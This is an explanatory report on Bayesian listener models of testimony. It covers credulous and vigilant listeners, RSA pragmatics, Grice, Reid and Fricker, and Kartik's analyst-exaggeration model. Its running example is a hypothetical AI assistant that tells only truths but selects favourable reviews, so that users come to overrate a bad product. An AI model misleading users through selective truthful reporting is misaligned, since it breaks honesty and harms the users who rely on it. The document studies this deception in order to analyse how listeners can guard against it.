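# Credulous and vigilant listener models: judging what a strategic speaker makes people believe

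## What a Bayesian listener assumes about a speaker

Credulous and vigilant listener models are mathematical descriptions of how people revise their beliefs when somebody tells them something. Linguists, psychologists, economists and philosophers all use models of this kind. Unlike a thermometer reading, a remark depends on somebody's decision to mention the facts as well as on the facts themselves, so a listener who wants to learn from it needs some view of how the speaker made that decision. A credulous listener assumes that the speaker is informative and impartial, whatever the speaker really wants. A vigilant listener allows that the speaker may have its own interests and discounts what it hears accordingly. The two models differ most when the speaker is strategic, meaning that it chooses words for their effect on the listener's beliefs or actions, in its own interest. The choice between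 them also matters for judging an AI assistant that tells a user nothing false but may still have left the user with the wrong idea.

### Bayes' rule for utterances

Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The listener starts with a prior, the probability it gives each possible state of the world before anyone speaks, and ends with a posterior, the probability it gives each state afterwards. When the evidence is an utterance, the rule reads:

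P(state | utterance) ∝ P(utterance | state) × P(state)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener calculates the right-hand side for every state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. P(state) is the prior, and P(utterance | state) is the probability that the speaker would choose this utterance if that state were the actual one. This second factor is the listener's speaker model, which Bayes' rule does not specify.

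A Bayesian listener's update depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of hearing an utterance in each possible situation. Suppose a tailor tells every customer that the coat fits. The probability of hearing "it fits" is 1 whether or not the coat fits, so the customer's posterior equals the prior. If another tailor says it only when the coat does fit, the same words settle the question. The words mean the same thing in both shops, but the tailors use them differently. A customer who is wrong about a tailor's habit can therefore do the calculation correctly and still get the wrong answer. Such a customer is a misspecified listener, meaning one whose speaker model differs from how the speaker really behaves. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) describe a listener who fills in these probabilities by imagining what a hypothetical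 speaker would choose to say in different circumstances, and who reaches different conclusions under different assumptions about that speaker's goals.

### The cooperative speaker

The best-known proposal about what listeners assume comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that people treat a conversation as a joint enterprise and expect each other to contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and added maxims under four headings: Quantity (give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more), Quality (do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear, brief and orderly). In his opening example, a man asks a friend how a mutual acquaintance is getting on in his new job at a bank, and the friend replies that the acquaintance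 likes his colleagues and has not been to prison yet. The reply does not state that the acquaintance is the sort to give in to temptation, but the man may infer this by wondering why a cooperative speaker would mention prison. Grice called a conclusion that the words suggest but do not state an implicature.

Grice admitted he could offer little support for the assumption that speakers cooperate. He thought people plainly do mostly behave this way, if only because telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. He also wanted to show that anyone who cares about the goals of conversation has reason to follow the maxims, but was not certain he could. He noted that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead. His theory therefore presumes cooperation until something indicates otherwise.

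Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this presumption into arithmetic. Their model became the basis of the rational speech act framework, or RSA. In the simplest version, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke, in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out step by step, there are three layers of reasoning. Write s for a state and u for an utterance:

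Literal listener: L0(s | u) ∝ true(u, s) × P(s)

Speaker: S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(s | u) − cost(u)])

Pragmatic listener: L1(s | u) ∝ S1(u | s) × P(s)

The literal listener uses only the literal meaning of the words. The term true(u, s) equals 1 if utterance u is true in state s and 0 if it is false, so the listener eliminates the states where the utterance is false and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Bayes' rule would give the same answer if the speaker were equally likely to make the utterance in every state where it is true, so even the literal listener has a speaker model of sorts.

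The speaker in the middle layer, S1, knows the state and prefers utterances that would lead a literal listener to it, weighed against the effort of producing them. The larger the parameter α, the more reliably S1 picks the best utterance by this measure. The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule with S1 as its speaker model, reasoning about why the speaker chose these words and not others.

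Scontras and colleagues show that if all states are equally likely beforehand, the speaker's formula splits into factors for truth, informativeness (one divided by the number of states in which the utterance is true) and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. His maxim of Relation needs an extra term, which Goodman and Frank (2016) supply in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* by giving the conversation a topic and rewarding the speaker only for information about that topic.

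### A small reference game

Frank and Goodman's example has three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say a single word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The listener has to guess which object the speaker means. All three are equally likely at the start, the model puts no penalty on any word, and α is 1.

Suppose the listener hears "blue". A literal listener rules out the green square and assigns probability 0.5 each to the blue square and the blue circle. A pragmatic listener first works out what the speaker would have said in each case. If the speaker means the blue circle, "blue" gives a literal listener a 50% chance of being right, while "circle" makes it certain. "Circle" is twice as useful, so the speaker says it two times in three and says "blue" one time in three. If the speaker means the blue square, "blue" and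 "square" are equally useful, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. The pragmatic listener weights the two objects by these probabilities of hearing "blue", 1/2 and 1/3, and assigns 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle, since a speaker who meant the circle would more likely have said "circle".

The strength of the inference depends on α and the prior. Increasing α to 4 raises the probability of the blue square to about 0.89, because a speaker that careful would almost always say "circle" if it meant the blue circle. At the original α, if the listener has independent reason to think the blue circle is more than one and a half times as likely as the blue square, it will still favour the circle after hearing "blue".

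People behave much as the model predicts, at least in games like this one. Frank and Goodman asked one group of participants to bet on which word a speaker would use for an object. To measure the prior, they told a second group only that the speaker had used a word the participants did not know, and asked them to bet on the object. A third group heard the word and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the first group's bets and, once combined with the measured prior, at 0.99 with the third group's. The correlation was still 0.87 without the easy cases, where the model predicts 0 or 100.

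The experiment could not test whether participants would stop assuming the speaker was informative when they had reason to. They imagined a speaker who wanted to point out an object to them, and nobody stood to gain from a wrong guess. Goodman and Frank describe RSA as a model of listeners' "perhaps optimistic" assumptions about speakers, and treat speakers' actual rationality as a separate question.

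### Pragmatic does not mean suspicious

Literal and pragmatic listeners differ in whether they reason about the speaker's choice of words. This distinction is separate from the one between credulous and vigilant listeners, who differ in what they think the speaker's goals may be. The standard RSA listener is both pragmatic and credulous, because it reasons about why the speaker said "blue" but never considers that the speaker might want it to guess wrong.

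In the game, the listener's interpretation of "blue" depends on this assumption. A speaker with the opposite aim still says only true words, but prefers them in proportion to how little they help. It says "blue" two times in three when it has the blue circle in mind, because "circle" would identify the object, and half the time when it has the blue square in mind. A listener who knows this and hears "blue" therefore leans towards the circle.

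| Listener who hears "blue" | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pragmatic, expects a helpful speaker | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Pragmatic, expects an obstructive speaker | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Both pragmatic listeners use the same rule, prior and dictionary, but their conclusions point in opposite directions because they attribute different aims to the speaker. Aims that aren't hostile can also affect what a listener concludes. *Politeness*, a chapter of an online textbook on the framework, models a speaker who wants both to inform the listener and to spare their feelings. A listener who allows for both aims has reason to take "They're good", said of dismal home-made biscuits, as weaker praise than the words suggest.

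The literature has no settled vocabulary. Barnett and colleagues, who extend RSA to speakers arguing for a particular conclusion, call participants "pragmatic" if they expected strongly persuasive evidence and "literal" if they expected neutral, informative evidence. These labels are closer to what this report calls vigilant and credulous, respectively.

Listener models still usually assume that the speaker is cooperative. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), which applies RSA to answers to "why?" questions, states that its speaker is perfectly cooperative and has no goals of her own. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2025), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, observe that most work on interpreting discourse has long made the same assumption, and they take counterexamples from the courtroom. In one cross-examination, a lawyer presses a flight attendant on whether she falsified an incident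 report, and she answers that a colleague once corrected one. A listener who assumes she is cooperative would take this as an indirect but truthful denial, while one who remembers that the witness and lawyer want opposite things would notice the same implied denial but not readily trust it.

*Strategic Conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) analyses an older courtroom case that shows how the possible listeners differ. A prosecutor asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had an account in a Swiss bank. Bronston replied that the company had had one for about six months, in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account. A literal listener forms a true belief about the company and no false ones. A credulous pragmatic listener also believes the suggestion, so the extra sophistication leads to a false belief. The prosecutor, who had evidence of the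 personal account, understood the reply as a "no" and did not believe it. Asher and Lascarides conclude that a listener can draw an implicature without accepting it. They argue that Grice's theory has trouble with this because, on their reading, it derives the implicature from the speaker's cooperation, which the prosecutor had reason to doubt. Bronston was convicted of perjury, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

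### Credulity and vigilance

The word "credulous" recalls the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid's principle of credulity. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764; relevant part in *The Philosophy of Reid*), Reid argued that nature has given people two matching dispositions. By the principle of veracity they tend to speak the truth, and he thought even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for each lie. By the principle of credulity they tend to believe what others tell them. Reid thought credulity was inborn because it is unlimited in children until they meet with deceit, and experience then restrains it. If people learned to trust testimony by reasoning and experience, he argued, the most experienced would be the most trusting. Reid did not recommend believing everybody, and he counted the disinterestedness of witnesses among the things that can make testimony overwhelmingly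 strong. *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010) accordingly restates the principle as a rule with exceptions: accept what others assert unless something overrides it. On this version, people have to learn what the overriding factors are.

The term "vigilance" comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* by Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), who propose that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against being misinformed by others, whether by accident or on purpose. They mean the opposite of blind trust, not distrust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people don't fear collisions because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. They question the idea that people trust by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it, asking how anyone would notice such circumstances without already being vigilant. I think this is their best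 argument against Reid's modern followers.

The experimental evidence for default trust is weaker than it first seemed. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about made-up word meanings, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, suggesting that people believe a statement before they correct it. But as Sperber and colleagues point out, it made no difference to the participants whether these statements were false. When later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically.

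Sperber and colleagues hold that a reliable informant must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it with this audience. Either can vary with the topic and the occasion. Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. In the speaker model, competence concerns what the speaker has observed, and motive concerns what she is trying to achieve. RSA handles limited competence by letting the speaker choose words based on partial knowledge. For example, somebody who saw only crumbs on a plate may say that John ate "some" of the pizza because she cannot tell whether he ate all of it. The basic RSA model, however, fixes the speaker's motive in advance. Sperber and colleagues regard motive as the larger problem, because other people are on average mistaken no more often than we are, but their interests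 rarely match ours exactly.

### The two-review example

A small numerical example lets us compare the listeners exactly. A user doesn't know whether a product is good or bad and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. An AI assistant has read two reviews of it. Each review is favourable with probability 0.6 if the product is good and 0.4 if it is bad, and the reviews are independent given the product's quality. The assistant truthfully reports one of them. The user knows these probabilities and that there were two reviews, but never sees the other one.

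The assistant may follow either of two policies. An impartial assistant picks one of the two reviews at random. A selective assistant reports a favourable review unless both are unfavourable. Its chance of reporting a favourable review is therefore one minus the chance that both are unfavourable, which is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if the product is good and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it is bad.

| Probability of reporting a favourable review | Product good | Product bad |
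|---|---|---|
| Impartial assistant | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Selective assistant | 0.84 | 0.64 |

Each row is a speaker model that can be used in Bayes' rule. Both assistants are competent, since each has read both reviews, and honest in the narrow sense, since neither ever misquotes a review. Reid's credulity, the readiness to believe what others say, would therefore not harm the user if they believed only what the assistant literally said. The risk comes from what the user also assumes about how the assistant selected which review to mention.

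Suppose one review is favourable and the other is not. The two cancel out, so anyone who had read both would still put the probability that the product is good at 0.5. The selective assistant reports only the favourable one. What does the user then believe, and has the assistant misled the user even though it said nothing false?

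## The credulous listener and how it is exploited

A credulous listener may trust that what the speaker says is true, that what the speaker implies is true, and that the evidence the speaker mentions is representative of the evidence the speaker has. A strategic speaker can exploit all three assumptions, and only exploiting the first requires a false statement.

### Lies, hints and selected facts

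A speaker can exploit the first kind of trust with an ordinary lie. A man selling a car that has had four owners says that it has had one, and the buyer believes him and pays more. But anyone who checks the car's papers can catch him.

*Truthfully Misleading* (Reboul, 2021) gives a simple example of trust in what a speaker implies. Someone asks whether Peter has finished his homework and is told that he has done some exercises. The answer is literally true whether Peter has done part of the work or all of it. The listener will normally conclude that he has not finished, since a helpful speaker who knew that he had would have said so. If the speaker is Peter's sister, who knows that he has finished but wants their father to keep him indoors, she can use this true answer to make their father believe that he hasn't.

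The RSA model quantifies how much this changes a listener's belief. Suppose the father thinks it equally likely that Peter has done part of his homework or all of it, and α is 1. The speaker he imagines always says "some" if Peter has done part, because "all" would be false. If Peter has done everything, "all" is twice as informative as "some", so the speaker says "some" only one time in three. On hearing "some", the father therefore gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 to the false conclusion that Peter has work left, while a literal listener would stay at 0.5.

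Reboul explains why a dishonest speaker might prefer this to lying. Listeners check what they hear against what they already know, and a speaker caught lying loses her reputation. But the sister has not committed herself to the false conclusion. She can reply that her father misunderstood her, that what she said was true, or that she didn't know about the remaining exercises. People also tend to favour their own inferences over what others tell them, and the father drew this inference himself. Reboul contrasts such hints with presuppositions, as when somebody recommends John for a job "now that he has stopped drinking". While considering whether to hire John, the listener may not question the claim that he used to drink, but the speaker cannot later deny having conveyed it.

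A listener who assumes that the evidence is representative can be misled by a speaker who selects it. Suppose a fund manager tells a client about three years in which her fund beat the market and leaves out the seven in which it did not. If the client treats the three years as a random sample, he will overrate the fund. Selection is not always easy to distinguish from implying a falsehood, since mentioning only good years may also suggest that there were no bad ones. But in the two-review example, the user knows that a second review exists, and the assistant suggests nothing about its content. Even a user who ignores everything the assistant implies can be too trusting about why it picked this review.

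### What the credulous user believes

A credulous user in the two-review example assumes that the assistant is impartial. After a favourable report, Bayes' rule therefore gives:

P(good | favourable) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.60

After an unfavourable report, the same calculation gives 0.40. If the assistant really does pick a review at random, both answers are correct.

Now suppose the product is bad and the assistant is selective. 64% of the time it finds a favourable review to report, which leaves the user's belief that the product is good at 0.60. Otherwise it reports an unfavourable one, which leaves that belief at 0.40. The average belief is 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.528, so on average the assistant makes the user think slightly better of a bad product than they did before it spoke.

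| Credulous user's average belief that the product is good | Product good | Product bad | Both equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial assistant | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| Selective assistant | 0.568 | 0.528 | 0.548 |

The user is a misspecified listener who calculates correctly but assumes the assistant is impartial when it is selective. The right-hand column gives a way to detect this kind of error. If a listener's speaker model is correct, its posteriors must average out to its prior, because it expects good and bad news to balance. The credulous user expects a favourable report half the time, but the selective assistant gives one 74% of the time. The user also underreacts to an unfavourable report, which this assistant gives only when both reviews were unfavourable.

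The effect is small here because a single review is weak evidence and the assistant has only two to choose from. Suppose instead that it has read ten reviews of a bad product and reports three. It will find at least three favourable ones about 83% of the time, and a user who assumes those three were chosen at random will put the probability that the product is good at 0.77. A selective speaker can still report only reviews that exist, so it cannot offer a favourable one if all ten are unfavourable.

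### Exaggeration when some listeners are naive

In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) work out how much a biased speaker who is willing to say false things will exaggerate when only some listeners believe what it says. Their main application is a financial analyst who publishes a forecast to investors.

The starting point is an older economic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which the analyst's messages are cheap talk, meaning the analyst can send any message without penalty and nobody can check it. Every investor knows which way the analyst leans and allows for it. In equilibrium, speaker and listener each respond best to the other, and the listener's speaker model is correct. Investors' actions are then right on average, and the analyst's bias only reduces how much information reaches them. The analyst's choice of words for each kind of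 news is also arbitrary. The model therefore doesn't easily explain the finding, in financial research cited by Kartik and colleagues, that analysts' recommendations are too optimistic on average.

Their own model adds investors who believe whatever the analyst claims. In its simplest version, the analyst knows the true value x of a stock and publishes a claim m about it. Each investor then chooses an action y, such as the price at which to trade. An investor's ideal action is x, and the loss from any other is (y − x)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The analyst wants the investors' average action to be x + b, where b > 0 is his upward bias, and his loss is the square of any gap between the two.

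Let q be the fraction of investors who are naive, meaning that they believe the claim and act on m. The others are sophisticated and know the analyst's rule for turning values into claims. If the rule gives a different claim for every value, they can work backwards from m to x, and they act on x. The average action is therefore:

(1 − q) × x + q × m

The analyst wants this to equal x + b. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives his rule:

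m = x + b/q

No one who understands the rule has a reason to change their behaviour. The analyst already gets exactly the average he wants, and the sophisticated investors recover the true value by subtracting b/q from his claim.

If b = 1, q = 0.2 and the stock is worth 10, the analyst inflates his claim by 1/0.2 = 5 and publishes 15. The naive fifth of the market acts on 15, while the other four-fifths decode the claim and act on 10. The average action is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, so the analyst achieves his ideal, x + 1, even though 80% of the market knows he is inflating.

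Sophisticated investors undo whatever inflation they expect, so the analyst can raise the whole market by b only by misleading the naive investors. The fewer of them there are, the more the analyst must exaggerate to mislead each one far enough. The formula also gives the investors' losses, shown here for b = 1.

| Naive fraction | Claim inflated by | Loss to each naive investor | Average loss over all investors |
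|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 400 | 20 |

In this model, naive listeners lose more when a larger share of listeners is sophisticated. If an investor education campaign cut the naive fraction from 0.50 to 0.20, the investors it reached would no longer lose anything, but those it missed would lose so much more that the average loss across all investors would rise from 2 to 5.

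Discounting every claim by a fixed amount does not help either. Kartik and colleagues also allow for partially naive investors, who discount claims but not in the way the analyst's actual rule requires. Suppose the naive fifth of investors subtracts 2 from every claim. The analyst then inflates by 7 instead of 5, and these investors still act on x + 5. Their discount fails because the analyst knows about it and they do not adjust it when he inflates more.

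Sophisticated investors, however, do better than in the older model, because they learn x exactly rather than only roughly. Without the naive investors, the analyst would be tempted to exaggerate slightly more than his rule prescribes, to raise the sophisticated investors' beliefs too. He doesn't because any extra exaggeration would also raise the naive investors' beliefs further and take the average past his ideal.

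The analyst succeeds completely because he cares only about the average. Kartik and colleagues also consider a speaker who faces a single listener and does not know whether she is naive or sophisticated. If she is naive with probability 0.2, there is again an equilibrium in which he claims x + 5, but he no longer gets what he wants. A sophisticated listener acts on x, which is 1 too low for him, and a naive one acts on x + 5, which is 4 too high. His expected loss is 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 4² = 4. He would lose only 1 if he could commit to telling the truth and she knew it. Without that commitment, a sophisticated listener who heard a truthful claim of 10 would assume it was inflated and conclude that the value was 5. The speaker can inflate his claims in equilibrium even if the listener has no chance of being naive, as long as he thinks she might be.

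All this requires a state space unbounded above, meaning that there is no highest possible value and so no highest possible claim. On a scale that stops at 10, an analyst who knows that the value is 7 cannot claim 12. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyses bounded scales, using a speaker who is penalised for misreporting. Speakers with low values still inflate their claims in a way that listeners can decode. Speakers with high values have less room to inflate, so they cluster on the highest claims, where even a sophisticated listener cannot tell them apart. This cluster takes up a smaller share of a longer scale, so Kartik and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold approximately when the scale is long enough.

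They draw a lesson for financial regulation. Banks that publish research on companies may also want those companies' investment-banking business, and a "Chinese wall" between the two departments reduces this conflict of interest. In the older model, nobody is fooled on average and bias only makes the bank's research less informative, so the bank has its own reasons to remove the bias and no regulator needs to require a wall. With naive investors in the market, the bank can profit from systematically deceiving them and may not build the wall voluntarily. A legal requirement would then protect them, while sophisticated investors would interpret the research correctly either way. The formula supports reducing the bias, since halving b halves the exaggeration whatever the fraction of naive investors.

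The exact numbers are less certain than the direction of the effect. They require both the analyst and the sophisticated investors to know how many investors are naive; otherwise the sophisticated investors would subtract the wrong amount. In at least some cases there are other equilibria, including ones in which the analyst conveys only rough ranges, as in the older model. Kartik and colleagues define deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them to one's own advantage. The naive investors are plainly deceived by this definition, but it is harder to say whether listeners with a correct model of the speaker can ever be.

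### The case for trusting by default

Most speakers are not trying to move a market, so credulity usually causes little error. Suppose that 95% of assistants pick a review at random and 5% are selective, and that the user cannot tell which sort they have. After a favourable report, a user who accounted for this mixture would put the probability that the product is good at 0.598. A credulous user, who ignores the selective assistants, would put it at 0.600. The difference would hardly justify spending a minute finding out which sort of assistant this was. In psychology, truth-default theory is a similar defence of people's tendency to believe what they hear.

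This argument holds for a listener who meets speakers at random from a mostly honest population, but a listener often knows more about the speaker, for instance that the speaker earns a commission. It also depends on the number of dishonest speakers staying fixed, and easy victims may attract more of them.

Some philosophers defend a stronger claim, that listeners are entitled to trust by default and not merely likely to benefit from it. They disagree with others about what justifies a belief acquired from testimony, which in this debate means anything one person tells another. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must ultimately come from perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists hold that listeners may believe what people tell them unless they have a reason not to.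 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* notes that C. A. J. Coady was using both labels in 1973.

Anti-reductionists defend this entitlement in different ways, and Reid did so by comparing testimony with the senses. People trust their eyes without first proving them reliable, and Reid thought that whatever justifies this also justifies trusting testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* adds that the natural endowment Reid appeals to includes some sense of when not to trust a speaker.

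Coady argued against reductionism, the view that I may trust what someone tells me only after confirming that people generally tell the truth. If I check Alice's statement with Bill, I then have to check Bill's with Carly, and eventually I either return to Alice or go on for ever. Nor has anyone personally verified enough history, medicine and biology to know that testimony about them is usually right. If reductionism were true, people would know very little of what they think they know. Coady also argued, more ambitiously, that people could not communicate at all unless many of their beliefs were true. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* summarises this argument but sides with Hume.

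Tyler Burge tried to derive the entitlement from the nature of reason. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs his argument. First, an intelligible utterance is a sign of a rational speaker. Second, rationality is a sign of truth, because rational beings form their beliefs in ways that generally get things right. So an intelligible statement is, other things being equal, likely to be true. Burge recognized the objection that lying can be rational, and replied that reason also has the function of presenting the truth regardless of anyone's personal interest. A rational liar fails in that function, and a listener with no special reason to suspect such a failure may presume there is none.

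Graham accepts that people may trust by default but doubts Burge's explanation. Something can have a function without performing it reliably, as with sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although almost none do. Much testimony also reports what the speaker has seen or heard, and Burge later gave up the view that perception must be reliable by its nature. Reason might also have the function of guiding each person to the truth without having the further function of making them pass it on, and a strategic speaker exploits this difference. Burge's principle gives such a speaker only limited protection. A seller's commission is a personal interest of the kind he had in mind, so a buyer who knows about it has lost the default entitlement to trust the seller, or at least has a reason to think again.

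### Fricker's reply

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls the presumptive right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She concedes to Coady that nobody can justify their trust in testimony as a whole without relying on testimony, since everyone learned language and much else by simply believing what adults told them. But she denies that this matters, because a listener only has to decide whether to believe a particular speaker on a particular occasion, and can often check whether that speaker is trustworthy. Someone can know that a colleague is reliable about train times without having established that people in general tell the truth.

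In Fricker's analysis, a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if she is sincere in making it and competent enough on the matter that the statement will be true if she sincerely asserts it. The listener has a duty to monitor the speaker for signs that either condition fails. Much of this monitoring is unconscious, and it is enough that the listener would notice and respond to any such signs. While monitoring, the listener may presume that the speaker is sincere, and also that she is competent on everyday matters that people rarely get wrong, such as their own name or what they had for breakfast. On subjects where people are often mistaken, the listener needs to know something about this speaker's abilities.

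Fricker considers the objection that her position may seem close to the one she is attacking, which gives listeners a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy. She answers that such a right must excuse the listener from doing something, and that defenders who add a requirement to stay alert for warning signs have reintroduced the duty to assess the speaker. Some anti-reductionists do add this requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They and Fricker disagree mostly about whether the listener's alertness is part of what justifies the belief or only a condition on a right the listener already has.

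Fricker disputes Coady's argument from the possibility of communication. She agrees that if lying became common enough, listeners would stop responding to words in the usual way, and the language would wither or its words would change meaning. But she thinks a language could survive a good deal of lying before that happened, and the argument puts no limit on how often any one person lies. A listener therefore can't infer from the existence of English whether a strategic speaker, such as a particular salesman, is honest.

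Fricker's own position faces objections. It seems to deny that a three-year-old can know things because her parents told her, although according to the encyclopedia Fricker later exempted young children. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel also seems justified in believing the answer on little evidence. And if people are poor at spotting dishonesty, as some psychological research suggests, monitoring may add little to the reliability of their beliefs. These objections don't restore a blanket right to trust, and the encyclopedia also describes a case that challenges such a right. Somebody finds a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently written in English, and reads that tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but it would be odd to believe it.

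Both sides argue mainly about the first kind of credulity, trust that what the speaker says is true. The selective assistant would pass Fricker's test, since it is sincere and competent. A user could monitor it for insincerity and error throughout the conversation, find neither, and still arrive at 0.60. But Fricker also thinks that to judge a statement, the listener has to explain it, by forming enough of a theory of the speaker to understand why she made that assertion on that occasion. This would help, because a user who asked why the assistant had mentioned this review and not the other would have to consider that it might have been looking for a favourable one.

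## Discounting evidence that a persuader has selected

Suppose the user in the two-review example knows that the assistant wants them to think the product is good. They still can't see the other review, but they can work out how likely an assistant with that aim would be to report a favourable review, and use those probabilities in Bayes' rule. This makes them a vigilant listener, and it requires a speaker model that includes the speaker's aim.

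### Adding a persuasive aim to the speaker

Barnett and colleagues build such a model by giving the RSA speaker a second goal. The standard speaker prefers utterances that lead a literal listener to the true state s. Theirs also favours a particular conclusion g, which may be true or false, and prefers utterances that lead a literal listener to believe it:

U(u) = log L0(s | u) + β × log L0(g | u)

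The rest works as in standard RSA. The speaker chooses utterances in proportion to exp(α × U(u)), and the vigilant listener interprets an utterance by Bayes' rule, assuming that this speaker chose it.

The number β sets how much the speaker cares about persuading relative to informing. When β is 0, the second term disappears and the speaker is the cooperative speaker of standard RSA. When β is very large, the speaker picks whichever true utterance best supports g. The speaker still never says anything false, because a literal listener who heard a false utterance would give the true state a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The listener in this model knows g and β, though in practice people often have to infer them.

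In the two-review example, the assistant has a choice only if one review is favourable and the other is not. Either review would give the user the same amount of information about what the assistant has read, so the first term does not affect the choice. A literal listener's belief would move to 0.6 after the favourable review and 0.4 after the unfavourable one. With α at 1, the assistant's probabilities of choosing the favourable and unfavourable reviews are therefore in the ratio 0.6^β to 0.4^β.

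| β | Chance of reporting the favourable review from a mixed pair | User's belief after a favourable report | User's belief after an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.591 | 0.389 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.573 | 0.342 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 0.568 | 0.308 |

The impartial assistant has a β of 0, and the selective assistant has a very large β. A credulous user does the same calculation as a vigilant one but always sets β to 0.

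### What the vigilant user believes

The figures for the selective assistant come directly from its reporting probabilities. The two priors are equal and cancel out:

P(good | favourable) = 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.64) = 0.568

P(good | unfavourable) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.308

A favourable report raises the vigilant user's belief to 0.568, compared with 0.60 for the credulous user. This is an example of explaining away, in which a statement is weaker evidence because the speaker's own interest already accounts for it. The assistant would have a favourable review to report for 64% of bad products, so its report is weaker evidence that this product is good. An unfavourable report is stronger evidence than it would be from an impartial assistant, because this assistant gives one only when both reviews are unfavourable. The user then reaches the same belief as someone who had read both reviews.

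The vigilant user's posteriors average to the prior, unlike the credulous user's. The assistant gives a favourable report 74% of the time, and 0.74 × 0.568 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.50. The vigilant user will correctly guess whether the product is good 60% of the time with either assistant, so the selection doesn't make their guesses less accurate.

Suppose instead that the assistant has read ten reviews and reports one. The probability that at least one is favourable is 0.9999 for a good product and 0.994 for a bad one. A favourable report therefore raises the vigilant user's probability that the product is good to only 0.501, while the credulous user's still rises to 0.60. An unfavourable report would lower the vigilant user's probability to 0.017, but they will almost never hear one. The vigilant user's guesses are now right only 50.3% of the time, so they avoid being misled but learn almost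 nothing.

The best item from a large pool can still be informative. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic sample selection*, compare the highest results from a larger sample with the same amount of random data. They find that selection can help or harm the person deciding, depending on how the data are distributed. Suppose a seller takes ten measurements, each equal to the true value plus an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and reports the highest. The reported value is 1.54 too high on average, but a buyer who knows the rule can subtract 1.54. The remaining error has a standard deviation of only 0.59, so the buyer learns more than from one random measurement. If reviews are only favourable or unfavourable, the user learns much less from the best of ten, because it is nearly always favourable.

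The difference between the two listeners grows as reports accumulate. If the selective assistant reports on 25 separate pairs of reviews of the same bad product, it will typically produce 16 favourable reports and 9 unfavourable ones. The credulous user then puts the probability that the product is good at 0.94, and the vigilant user puts it at 0.05, so more evidence has made the credulous user more confident of something false. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, found the same pattern in a Bayesian model of selective truth-telling. Their credulous listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners took longer but recovered the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade.

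Vigilance can also be misplaced. If the assistant is impartial and the product is good, 25 reports will typically include 15 favourable and 10 unfavourable ones. A user who wrongly believes that the assistant is selective will treat each unfavourable report as proof of two bad reviews, and end up giving a probability of 0.02 to the product being good. This user's model of the assistant is as wrong as the credulous user's, and leads to an equally confident mistake.

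### Why weak evidence can backfire

So far, a favourable report has always raised the vigilant user's belief, if only slightly. When evidence comes in different strengths, a favourable report can lower it. Suppose the assistant has read ten reviews and reports three, including as many favourable ones as it can. If all three are favourable, the credulous user's belief rises to 0.77 and the vigilant user's to 0.54. If two are favourable and one is not, the credulous user's belief still rises, to 0.60, but the vigilant user's falls to 0.08, because the vigilant user infers that the assistant found only two favourable reviews among the ten.

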